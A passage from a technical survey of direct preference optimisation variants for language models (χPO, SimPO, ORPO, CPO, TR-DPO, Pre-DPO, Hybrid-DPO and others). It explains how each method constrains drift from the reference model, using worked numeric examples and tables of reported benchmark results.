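Here n is the number of pairs, N is the number of policies the model could represent, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and V bounds the differences in implicit reward. C measures coverage. It is the average of π*/π_ref over the responses of π*. If π* always gives a response that the reference gives half the time, C is 2. If the reference gives that response only 0.1% of the time, C is 1,000, and reaching the same bound takes 500 times as much data. χPO therefore competes with any policy that the reference covers well. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

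The theorem assumes that the responses in the data came from the reference model, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, and that the trained model can represent the optimal policy. V must also hold for every policy and every response, including those outside the data. The best β depends on C, which the developer does not know, but a fixed β still gives a somewhat weaker bound.

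### Experiments with χPO

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as judge. The win rates are averages over three runs:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

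At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the margin of error. χPO tolerates a very small β and long training far better than DPO, although it also lost about 8 percentage points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05. Its KL from the reference was much lower than DPO's at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from stronger regularisation, which a larger β would also give DPO. χPO also avoided the decline in the earlier tests by Nguyen and colleagues, which used a different base model.

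*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to unreliable labels. It keeps u + log u but replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the modelled preference probability and the label. If the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to the preference recorded by a wrong label, the logarithmic loss is 6.9, while the squared loss cannot exceed 1. IPO's squared loss has no such ceiling because it applies to the margin rather than the probability.

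SquareχPO's guarantee has the same coverage coefficient as χPO's, plus terms for corrupted labels and for labels that the developer flips at random to protect annotators' privacy. The experiment used GPT-2-large and 1,697 synthetic pairs about financial decisions, with about 38% of labels flipped for privacy and 10% corrupted. SquareχPO won 67.0% of comparisons with the SFT model when labels were corrupted before the privacy flips and 60.0% when they were corrupted afterwards. χPO won 64.2% and 59.8%. SquareχPO's gains over χPO could be noise, since there were only about 170 test prompts, and the experiment did not measure drift.

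### Separating variety from closeness to the reference

Reverse KL combines two quantities. It equals the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference, which is low when the policy's responses are likely under the reference, minus the policy's entropy, which is high when its responses vary. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each part its own weight. With w for the weight on entropy and β for the weight on cross-entropy, their Soft Preference Learning (SPL) loss is

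-log σ( w × absolute margin - β × the same difference under the reference ).

Setting w = β gives DPO. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref^(β/w) · exp(r/w), which is the DPO optimum raised to the power β/w and renormalised. The ratio w/β therefore acts as a sampling temperature for whole responses.

If 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B and the reference model produces both equally often, DPO's optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces A 99.9999% of the time. Raising w to 0.2 lowers this to 99.9%, and w = 1 matches the annotators' 80%. DPO with β = 1 would also give 80%, but it would pull the model much more strongly towards the reference.

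SPL makes responses more varied but doesn't keep them closer to the reference, because more entropy can itself cause drift. Suppose annotators are indifferent between two responses that the reference gives 99% and 1% of the time. DPO's optimum keeps these proportions, but SPL's optimum at w/β = 2 raises the second response to 9%.

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH and compared SPL with DPO models sampled at higher token-level temperatures. SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. In six of them, it beat every sampling method they tried. On mathematics, DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where a single concentrated guess is often right. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, SPL outperformed ordinary DPO by 10% and temperature-scaled DPO by 4%,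 and it needed 84 attempts to match DPO's 128. SPL models were also better calibrated than DPO models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, with similar accuracy.

### Responses outside the data

Every f-DPO loss depends only on u for the two responses in each pair. In the earlier example with two contradictory pairs, any policy that gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability also gives them equal u, so the f'(u) terms cancel. The policy that gives the unjudged third response 98% of the time therefore has the same loss as the reference under every divergence, including χPO's.

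The choice of divergence affects how the loss changes when both responses in a pair lose probability. The table compares two policies with a relative margin of 10, at β = 0.1. It shows the value inside σ before any clipping, and a larger value means a lower loss.

| Loss | Log-ratios 5 and -5 | Log-ratios -20 and -30 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.5 | 1 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 2.4 | about 650,000 |
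| Forward KL | 15 | about 1 trillion |
| χPO | 16 | 1 |

χPO has the higher loss for the second policy, in which both responses have nearly vanished. The Jensen-Shannon, α-divergence and forward KL losses are lower for it, although the divergences behind the last two would penalise such a collapse heavily if they covered the whole distribution. Their losses inherit the derivative of the penalty but not the penalty itself. This does not mean that training will find the second policy, but the loss does nothing to prevent it.

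χPO's guarantee reaches unseen responses through its assumptions. In the four-response example, the policy had to follow from one of two reward functions, which fixed the probability of every response. The limit V similarly rules out policies that make any response vastly more common. A neural network does not automatically obey either restriction, and clipping the loss only affects pairs in the data. The unseen responses to a typical prompt also hold nearly all of the reference's probability, so the result depends heavily on how well the model generalises.

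### Constraints on tokens and features

At each position, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, even though the recorded response uses only one of them. A constraint on these full distributions can therefore cover tokens that the recorded response doesn't use, without any new sampling.

Such a constraint may be useful because drift is uneven across tokens, and a limit on the whole response can allow extreme changes to a few of them. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compares DPO models with their Mistral-7B reference and finds large differences in probability for a small share of tokens. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, and it lost more when the KL constraint was weaker, which helps to explain why weakly constrained DPO models write longer answers.

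Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, add forward KL at each position. They start from an objective with a reverse KL penalty on every token and measure the value of a token relative to the reference's average choice at that point. Subtracting the reference's average of log(π/π_ref) is the same as adding forward KL, so the value inside σ in their first loss, TDPO₁, becomes

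β × ( relative margin + forward KL along the chosen response - forward KL along the rejected response ).

If the relative margin is 10 and the KL sums are 3 for the chosen response and 8 for the rejected one, the corrected margin is 5. The model can lower the loss by drifting less from the reference along the rejected response, where Zeng and colleagues had observed DPO's KL growing faster. But drifting further along the chosen response also lowers the loss, and because the correction depends on the difference between the two sums, adding 20 to both leaves the loss unchanged. Zeng and colleagues modify the loss further after analysing its gradient, and report a better balance of quality and variety than DPO on film reviews and single-turn dialogue.

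*Se-DPO* (2026) generalises the penalty by giving each token position its own KL coefficient. Halving the coefficient at one position doubles the weight of that token's implicit reward and lets the policy move further from the reference model there.

*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes feature-level preference optimisation (FPO), which applies the constraint inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. FPO keeps these features close to those of the reference model, which are computed in advance. The paper presents this as a substitute for KL at every token that needs less computation and gives more varied output. However, similar features do not guarantee similar output probabilities, so FPO limits drift less directly than KL does.

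Token-level and feature-level constraints are still computed on the text in the dataset. TDPO can detect that the policy has become more likely to choose a different fifth word, but not how the policy would continue after that word. Measuring drift in those continuations requires sampling new text from either the reference or the current policy.

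## Can the reference model be left out?

DPO compares the policy with its reference only on the responses in the dataset, so it restrains drift loosely. Reference-free methods drop the comparison. Their designers say they do this mainly because using the reference takes memory and time and creates a mismatch between what the model learns in training and how it generates text.

### Cost and mismatch

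DPO makes four forward passes for each pair, while a reference-free loss needs two (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024, *ORPO*). In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that their reference-free method cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation, using Llama-3-8B on eight H100 GPUs. They acknowledge that DPO could use as little memory if the reference model were run separately, so these savings are a fairly weak argument for leaving it out.

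The mismatch matters more, because when the reference favours the rejected response, the implicit rewards can rank the pair correctly while the policy still favours the rejected response, as in the earlier example where it remained 2.7 times as likely. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training on UltraFeedback, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability per token in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit rewards ranked correctly.

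This is a defect only if ranking pairs correctly by absolute probability leads to better responses. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* gives a reason for doubt. The researchers ran DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models at several values of β. They measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability:

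| β | Win rate, Mistral | Win rate, Tülu 2 | Pairs ranked correctly, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | unusable output | 70.4% |

A weaker KL constraint helped at first, and the best values of β were well below the 0.1 used for Zephyr and Tülu 2. But as β fell further, the models' ranking of preference pairs kept improving even after their responses had started to get worse. At β = 0.005, the Mistral model ranked the most pairs correctly but had its lowest win rate of any DPO run.

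Average log-probability is also only loosely related to how models generate text. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts, often uses this average to compare them. Sampling picks one token at a time and never compares whole responses, and Meng and colleagues used sampling to generate their AlpacaEval 2 answers.

### SimPO

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) replaces the log-ratio with the policy's average log-probability per token:

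loss = -log σ( β × average for the chosen response - β × average for the rejected response - γ ).

The average is a response's log-probability divided by its number of tokens. β scales the difference between the two averages, and γ is a margin that the scaled difference should exceed.

Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 50:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
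| Total log-probability | -80 | -50 | -30 |
| Average per token | -0.8 | -1.0 | 0.2 |

The rejected response has a much higher total log-probability, mostly because it is shorter. A loss based on totals would push the model to close this gap of 30, and so to inflate the probability of long text. The average log-probability is already higher for the chosen response. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the value inside σ is 2 × 0.2 - 1 = -0.6, and the loss is 1.04. DPO needs averaging less because its reference model also gives long responses low log-probabilities, and subtracting these cancels much of the effect of length.

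Unlike the target in IPO, γ does not stop the margin from growing. In this example, the scaled difference reaches γ when the averages differ by 0.5. The loss is 0.69 at that point and falls to 0.31 when the averages differ by 1. A larger γ only keeps the gradient large until the margin is wider.

SimPO's β multiplies the average log-probability per token, so its usual values of 2 to 2.5 aren't directly comparable with DPO's 0.1. For a response of 100 tokens, β = 2 multiplies the total log-probability by 0.02.

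SimPO's β is an entropy coefficient, not a KL coefficient. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the core of SimPO from an objective that adds β times the policy's entropy to the average reward. The algebra is the same as for DPO but without the reference, and gives r(y) = β log π_opt(y) + β log Z. Soft Preference Learning reduces to the same objective when its weight on cross-entropy is zero. The derivation doesn't produce the division by length or the margin γ, which are practical additions.

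In the earlier example of two equally good responses that the starting model gives 99% and 1% of the time, the optimal policy under the entropy objective gives each response half the time, whatever the value of β. That policy's reverse KL from the starting model is 1.61. So at the optimum, a larger β pulls the policy towards an even spread over all possible text rather than towards the starting model.

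SimPO's loss doesn't include the reference model, but in experiments by Meng and colleagues, a larger β still lowered SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model, though less sharply than it lowered DPO's. This is likely because, as in DPO, a larger β makes the gradient shrink sooner as the model learns to favour the preferred response over the rejected one.

### ORPO and CPO

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) merges SFT and preference training into one stage. Hong and colleagues designed it after noticing that SFT on chosen responses alone also raised the probability of the rejected ones. Their loss is

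next-token loss on the chosen response - λ log σ( log[ odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ] ).

The odds are P/(1 - P), where P is the exponential of the average log-probability, a typical per-token probability. If the averages for the two responses are -0.5 and -0.8, the values of P are 0.61 and 0.45, and the odds are 1.54 and 0.82. The logarithm of the odds ratio is 0.64, while the logarithm of the probability ratio is only 0.3. The odds ratio therefore reaches a given value with less separation between the two responses. Hong and colleagues chose it for this reason, after finding that a plain probability ratio suppressed rejected responses too strongly when combined with SFT.

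In this example, the next-token loss is 0.5 per token and the preference term is 0.42. With λ = 0.1, which Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, the preference term adds only 0.04 to the loss, so ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild penalty on rejected responses. Because ORPO can start from a pretrained model, there may be no SFT model to measure drift from.

CPO (contrastive preference optimisation), which Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed for machine translation, starts from DPO and replaces the reference with a uniform distribution. Every response then has the same reference probability, so the reference cancels. Adding a next-token loss gives

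loss = -log σ( β × absolute margin ) - log π(chosen).

Xu and colleagues justify the first term with a bound. If the reference were an ideal policy that exactly matched the distribution of chosen responses, the DPO loss would be at most a constant more than the loss with a uniform reference. The second term comes from a limit on the forward KL between that ideal distribution and the policy, so it ties the policy to the chosen responses rather than to the starting model. In their data the two overlapped, because the starting model had written between 31% and 46% of the chosen translations, depending on the language.

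The next-token loss determines whether these methods detect a shared fall in probability. Take the earlier pair with reference log-probabilities of -50 and -48, and assume that both responses have 100 tokens. Log-ratios of 5 and -5 and log-ratios of -20 and -30 then give these losses:

| Loss | Log-ratios 5 and -5 | Log-ratios -20 and -30 |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
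| CPO, β = 0.1 | 45.4 | 70.4 |

SimPO, like DPO, cannot distinguish the two policies. ORPO and CPO can, although neither controls which other responses gain probability.

### What limits drift without a reference

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model stayed reasonably small. They attribute this to a low learning rate, preference data that cover many subjects and tasks, and the tendency of language models to learn new material without forgetting the old. They used learning rates from 0.0000003 to 0.000001 and trained for one epoch with 128 pairs per batch, or about 500 updates on UltraFeedback. However, they measured KL on held-out chosen responses, not on text generated by the trained model, so they could have missed drift towards responses unlike those in the data.

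In one set-up, a smaller β gave better responses despite a higher KL divergence. Meng and colleagues suggest that keeping a model close to a weak reference may not be worthwhile. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs but warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. Unlike χPO, SimPO has no term that penalises the policy for making rare responses common. However, Çağatan and Akgün could not reproduce χPO's results.

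Length normalisation turned out to be essential. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two Mistral-7B models, one that the team had fine-tuned on open data and one already tuned to follow instructions:

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

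Without length normalisation, SimPO models produced long, repetitive text and did worse than DPO. The correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. This suggests that DPO's reference model partly corrects for length. Adding length normalisation to DPO helped the Mistral-Base model, whose training data had a strong length bias, but not Mistral-Instruct.

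A larger margin γ tends to increase drift. As γ rose, the models ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the chosen responses became less likely, and the win rate rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation, caused here by a larger γ rather than by more training or a smaller β.

Meng and colleagues also tried adding a next-token loss to SimPO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, closer to the model's 68.7% before preference training. But the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, which erased much of the gain in open-ended responses.

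For CPO, the next-token loss may matter more than removing the reference. Xu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter translation model and scored its translations from English with an automated quality metric. CPO raised the average score from 82.7 to 85.7, while DPO lowered it to 82.1. Either CPO term alone did worse than both together, and adding the next-token loss also improved DPO significantly. Training was also restricted to one epoch and to LoRA weights, which added 0.1% to the model's size.

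To test how much SimPO depends on its learning rate, Çağatan and Akgün trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which works well for DPO on this task, SimPO over-optimised at all five values of the margin γ from 0 to 2. The probabilities of the responses fell sharply, and larger margins made this worse. SimPO performed much better at 0.0000002. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, SimPO had worked at the higher rate with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a safe learning rate depends on the model and the task. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once.

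They also offer an explanation for why SimPO works without a reference model. The DPO loss subtracts the reference model's margin between the two responses from the policy's margin, while SimPO subtracts a constant. During a DPO run, the average reference margin per batch stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a constant could approximate it. But averaging over a batch hides differences between pairs, which a constant cannot reproduce.

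Training on a fixed dataset also gives SimPO protection that online training lacks. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models by reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. Unlike the penalty, the bonus rewards any text to which the policy assigns low probability, so nothing pulls the policy back towards its starting point. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the runs with a KL penalty were stable, but those with an entropy bonus quickly over-optimised. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at one-twentieth of that rate, with every bonus strength tested. The 1-billion-parameter model trained stably at one-tenth of the rate, but did just as well without the bonus.

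### Does DPO do better with its reference?

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* includes a more direct test of whether the reference is necessary. The researchers simply deleted it from the DPO loss, leaving -log σ(β × absolute margin). They also tried a prompt-free reference, which uses the starting model's probability for a response without showing it the prompt. With the best β for each loss, the Mistral model gave these results on AlpacaEval 2:

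| Loss | Best β | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 7.6% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.3% | 359 |
| Prompt-free reference | 0.01 | 13.6% | 389 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.8% | 745 |

A β of 100 makes the loss behave almost like a hinge loss. The gradient is large for any pair the policy ranks wrongly, but it nearly vanishes once the absolute margin reaches about 0.05. The researchers suggest that the higher entropy that comes with a large β helped prevent degeneration. Even so, the model's answers were about twice as long as the DPO model's, as expected from a loss based on total log-probabilities.

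This result agrees with the ablation by Meng and colleagues, in which SimPO without length normalisation also did worse than DPO. Both studies show that removing the reference without replacing it is harmful. The study behind the present result did not test SimPO itself, so the two do not conflict over it.

Tuning can explain the disagreement over ORPO. An ORPO model scored 14.7% on the public AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, above the 13.4% of Zephyr, a DPO model trained at β = 0.1. But DPO at β = 0.01 scored 16.3%, higher than the ORPO model.

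Tuning is a less convincing explanation for SimPO's lead over DPO. Meng and colleagues tried DPO at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, a range that includes the best value for Mistral in the other study, and searched four learning rates for each method. Their DPO score of 15.1% is close to the other study's 16.3%, and SimPO's 21.5% is well above both. SimPO did get a wider search, with 12 combinations of β and γ against three values of β for DPO. But the standard error of these win rates is only about one percentage point, so the wider search is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

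The two studies also trained differently. One used a single epoch, while the other used up to three and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is a poor guide to response quality. Neither compared the methods at equal KL divergence from the reference model, measured on the policy's own responses. SimPO could therefore be ahead because it improves responses more for the same amount of drift, or because it drifts further from the reference model.

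## Should the reference model be updated, replaced or ignored for some pairs?

Some researchers keep a reference model in DPO but change how they use it, without changing the preference data. They update the reference to follow the policy during training, use a stronger model as the reference, or ignore the reference for pairs that it ranks wrongly.

### A reference that follows the policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, propose TR-DPO, where TR stands for "trust region". It has two versions. Write θ for the policy's parameters and θ_ref for the reference's. The soft update, applied after every training step, is a weighted average:

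θ_ref ← α θ + (1 - α) θ_ref.

The hard update copies the policy every τ steps:

θ_ref ← θ.

A hard update copies the policy into the reference, which returns every relative margin to zero. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 22 has a gradient factor of about 0.01, and copying restores it to 0.05, its value at the start of training. The soft update has a similar effect continuously, except at α = 0, which gives ordinary DPO. At α = 0.6, the reference's parameters are on average less than one step old, so margins stay close to zero and every pair's gradient factor stays close to its starting value.

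Each reset also lets the policy move further from the starting model. Suppose that the starting model gives two responses equal probability, the reward gap is 1, β is 1, and training reaches the optimum before each hard update:

| Stage | Probability of the better response | KL from the current reference | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.07 | 0.33 |
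| 3 | 95% | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Each stage multiplies the odds of the better response by e, so three stages end at the same policy as a single DPO run with β = 1/3. If training always reached the optimum, updating the reference would be equivalent to lowering β, and both would give the same reward at the same KL. Any advantage at equal KL must therefore come from the optimisation path.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that resetting the reference could help by restoring curvature to the DPO loss. If the chosen responses have started to lose probability by the time the loss flattens, too little slope and curvature remain to reverse the fall. This explanation is incomplete because a small β, as they acknowledge, also keeps the loss from flattening, yet ordinary DPO over-optimised at small values of β.

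The experiments support the claim better than the theory does. In the tree experiment that Rafailov and colleagues designed, DPO again moved probability onto paths outside the preference pair. On average over 100 runs, both versions of TR-DPO made those paths less likely and the chosen path more likely.

To test this on real text, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogues at several values of β, with α = 0.6 or τ = 512. GPT-4 scored the answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 on qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the team plotted the average score against KL divergence from the original SFT model. At low KL, DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same. As KL increased, DPO's scores began to fall, while TR-DPO's rose to a higher peak. IPO also did better with a moving reference.

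TR-DPO needed a larger β than DPO (0.03 rather than 0.01) to stay equally close to the SFT model, as measured by KL divergence. At the same KL, TR-DPO gave both the chosen and the rejected responses more probability than DPO did, which suggests that less probability had moved to text outside the data. This evidence is indirect because the responses in the data hold only a tiny share of the total probability.

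### How often to update

Updating the reference model too often made TR-DPO worse than DPO. The table shows results for Pythia 2.8B on 500 HH prompts, with GPT-4 as judge and ties left out. The number of updates follows from the dataset and batch sizes.

| Steps between hard updates | Updates in one epoch | TR-DPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 19 | 29.6% | 51.0% |
| 128 | 9 | 39.8% | 40.0% |
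| 256 | 4 | 41.0% | 35.0% |
| 512 | 2 | 41.8% | 34.2% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 42.8% | 34.6% |

For Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback, frequent updates worked better. TR-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2 when the reference model was updated every 32 steps (about 14 times in the epoch), but only 20.3% with a single update after 256 steps. DPO scored 18.2%, a figure taken from earlier work by Meng and colleagues rather than a new run. Intervals shorter than 16 steps made training unstable, as did α = 0.9. The best interval therefore depends on the model and data.

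The Reddit summaries provide weaker evidence. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model and τ = 512, TR-DPO won 49.4% of comparisons and DPO won 41.0%. But an epoch on this dataset has about 573 steps, so the reference changed once, about 60 steps before the end. That late change is unlikely to explain the whole gap. At 12 billion parameters, TR-DPO with the same setting won 42.0% and DPO won 45.6%.

TR-DPO took 3–4% longer to train than DPO. It also rules out computing the reference's log-probabilities in advance, which would save memory. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which studies repeated rounds of DPO, warns that if noisy preferences have distorted the policy, using it as the next reference carries the distortion into the next objective, where it can grow.

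### Staged references

Stepwise DPO (*sDPO*; Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) updates the reference model in stages. It divides the available preference data into parts and runs DPO on each in turn. The model from one stage becomes both the starting policy and the reference for the next.

Kim and colleagues describe the reference as a lower bound. The DPO loss falls as the policy's absolute margin rises above the reference's, so if the reference has higher margins, the policy needs higher margins to reach the same loss. The bound isn't strict, because the average loss can be low even if the policy doesn't exceed the reference's margin on every pair.

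The experiments started from an SFT version of SOLAR, a model with 10.7 billion parameters. The first stage used about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca, and the second used about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. OpenOrca came first because the SFT model already ranked more of its pairs correctly. After the first stage, the average reference margin on UltraFeedback had risen from -38.6 to -25.1, although the model had not yet been trained on that dataset.

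The main measure was average accuracy on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness:

| Training | Average score | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.51 | 58.80 |
| DPO on all data at once | 72.67 | 67.90 |
| sDPO, easier dataset first | 74.31 | 72.45 |
| sDPO, random division | 72.56 | 67.81 |

When the data was divided at random, sDPO did no better than DPO, even though it still updated the reference between stages. The gain therefore depended on the order of the data. Kim and colleagues don't report an experiment with the easier dataset first and a fixed reference, which would show whether the update contributed at all. They also don't report KL from the SFT model, so we can learn little about drift from their results.

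### Stronger and guiding references

The reference can also be a model other than the one the policy starts from. A larger β then pulls the policy towards that model and possibly away from its own starting point. The relative margins also no longer start at zero.

Kim and colleagues compared three references for two Mistral-7B models, using the same four-benchmark average:

| Reference | Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B |
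|---|---|---|
| The SFT model itself | 68.87 | 68.41 |
| SOLAR-0-70B | 67.86 | 68.90 |
| Intel-7B-DPO | 70.13 | 69.72 |

The best reference was a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through preference training, not the much larger SOLAR model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* tested two stronger references and reports a compatible finding, that a stronger reference improved results only when it resembled the model being trained, probably in its architecture or pretraining data. The two models did not need to share a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens.

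A developer can make a compatible reference by training the same model twice. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) first train an SFT model with DPO or SimPO. They then return to the original SFT model and train it with DPO on the same data, using the model from the first run as a "guiding reference".

The guide changes how much each pair counts. A pair's weight in the DPO gradient, σ(-β × relative margin), normally starts at 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and the first run raised one pair's margin by 20 but lowered another's by 5. At the start of the second run, their relative margins are -20 and 5, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.38. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs the model learned in the first run.

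Pan and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The second run raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 percentage points on average. The gain did not come simply from more training, as this comparison with two epochs of ordinary DPO shows:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one epoch | 10.5% | 36.3% |
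| DPO, two epochs | 11.0% | 35.2% |
| Pre-DPO with a DPO guide | 12.5% | 39.3% |

The best β for Pre-DPO was usually larger than for DPO. For the two base models, it was 0.05 and 0.2, compared with 0.005 for DPO. In Pre-DPO, β ties the policy to the guide, which had already moved away from the SFT model, so a larger β doesn't mean that the policy stayed nearer the SFT model. Pan and colleagues did not measure the distance between the policy and the SFT model.

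Kim and colleagues warn against using a reference model already trained on the same preference data. After their second stage, the average margin on UltraFeedback jumped to 84.35, which they interpret as overfitting. However, they did not train a model against this reference. Pre-DPO does use a reference model trained on the same preference data.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the guide should be trained on the same data as the policy by splitting UltraFeedback into two halves and training a guide on each. For policies trained on the first half, DPO scored 11.6%, while Pre-DPO scored 13.9% with the guide from the same half and 12.9% with the guide from the other half. For policies trained on the second half, the corresponding scores were 13.9%, 14.1% and 13.8%. Training the guide on the same data therefore did no visible harm, but its benefit was small and inconsistent.

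### Ignoring the reference when it ranks a pair wrongly

Even a better reference model ranks many pairs wrongly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on UltraFeedback with three versions of Llama-3-8B. Even after training with SimPO, the model gave the rejected response a higher total log-probability in about 45% of pairs.

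When the reference favours the rejected response, DPO's training signal can weaken before the policy prefers the chosen one. Suppose β is 1, the reference's margin is -3 and the policy's is -1. The policy still favours the rejected response, but its margin relative to the reference is already 2, so the pair's weight has fallen to σ(-2) = 0.12. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction".

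Their method, Hybrid-DPO, replaces a negative reference margin with zero:

loss = -log σ( β × [ absolute margin - max(0, reference margin) ] ).

In the example, the weight rises to σ(1) = 0.73. When the reference already favours the chosen response, the loss is the same as DPO's. The table compares weights at β = 1, where the reference-free loss uses only the absolute margin:

| Reference margin | Policy margin | DPO | Reference-free | Hybrid-DPO |
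|---|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | -3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| -3 | -1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| -3 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Hybrid-DPO's weight always equals the larger of the other two weights. It therefore never restrains the policy more than DPO does, and it restrains the policy less on pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. If the true reward gap is 1, the reference margin is -3 and β = 1, the optimal absolute margin is -2 under DPO and 1 under Hybrid-DPO. The margin therefore moves by 1 from the reference under DPO and by 4 under Hybrid-DPO. DPO's result is also the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, so Hybrid-DPO trades some closeness to the reference for ranking more pairs correctly.

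The effect is much weaker at the small values of β that developers often use. At β = 0.01, the weights in the main example are 0.495 for DPO and 0.502 for Hybrid-DPO. At this β, the weights differ substantially only when the margins are larger. For example, with a reference margin of -100 and a policy margin of -50, the weight is 0.38 for DPO and 0.62 for Hybrid-DPO.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two losses at β = 0.01, using the same SFT version of Llama-3-8B as both the starting point and the reference. Hybrid-DPO raised the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%, and its answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.8%, compared with 24.3% for DPO and 26.1% for DPO with a tuned SFT term.

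The raw win rate rose by more, from 21.9% to 28.5%, but longer answers may explain part of that improvement. Hybrid-DPO does not normalise for length, and on pairs with a negative reference margin it also loses the partial length correction that the reference provides.

The full version of Hybrid-DPO adds two further changes. It uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference, and it subtracts a fixed margin of 10 from the difference inside the loss, which keeps the weight on every pair higher for longer. An ablation with Llama-3-8B separates their effects. The last column averages raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 across the base and instruction-tuned models:

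| Version | Length-controlled, Base | Length-controlled, Instruct | Average change from full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hybrid-DPO | 34.7% | 49.5% | – |
| Without the added margin | 33.2% | 47.4% | -1.5 points |
| Without the stronger reference | 29.3% | 45.3% | -4.1 points |
| Without either | – | – | -4.2 points |
| DPO | 24.3% | 40.9% | -8.9 points |

Removing the two additions reduces the average gain over DPO from 8.9 points to about 4.7, which leaves about 4.7 points for clipping the reference margin. The added margin made almost no difference without the stronger reference. The ablation doesn't include ordinary DPO with the same SimPO-trained reference, and Pre-DPO suggests that this reference would have improved DPO too. Yuan and colleagues did not report KL divergence from the starting model, so part of the gain may come from allowing more drift.

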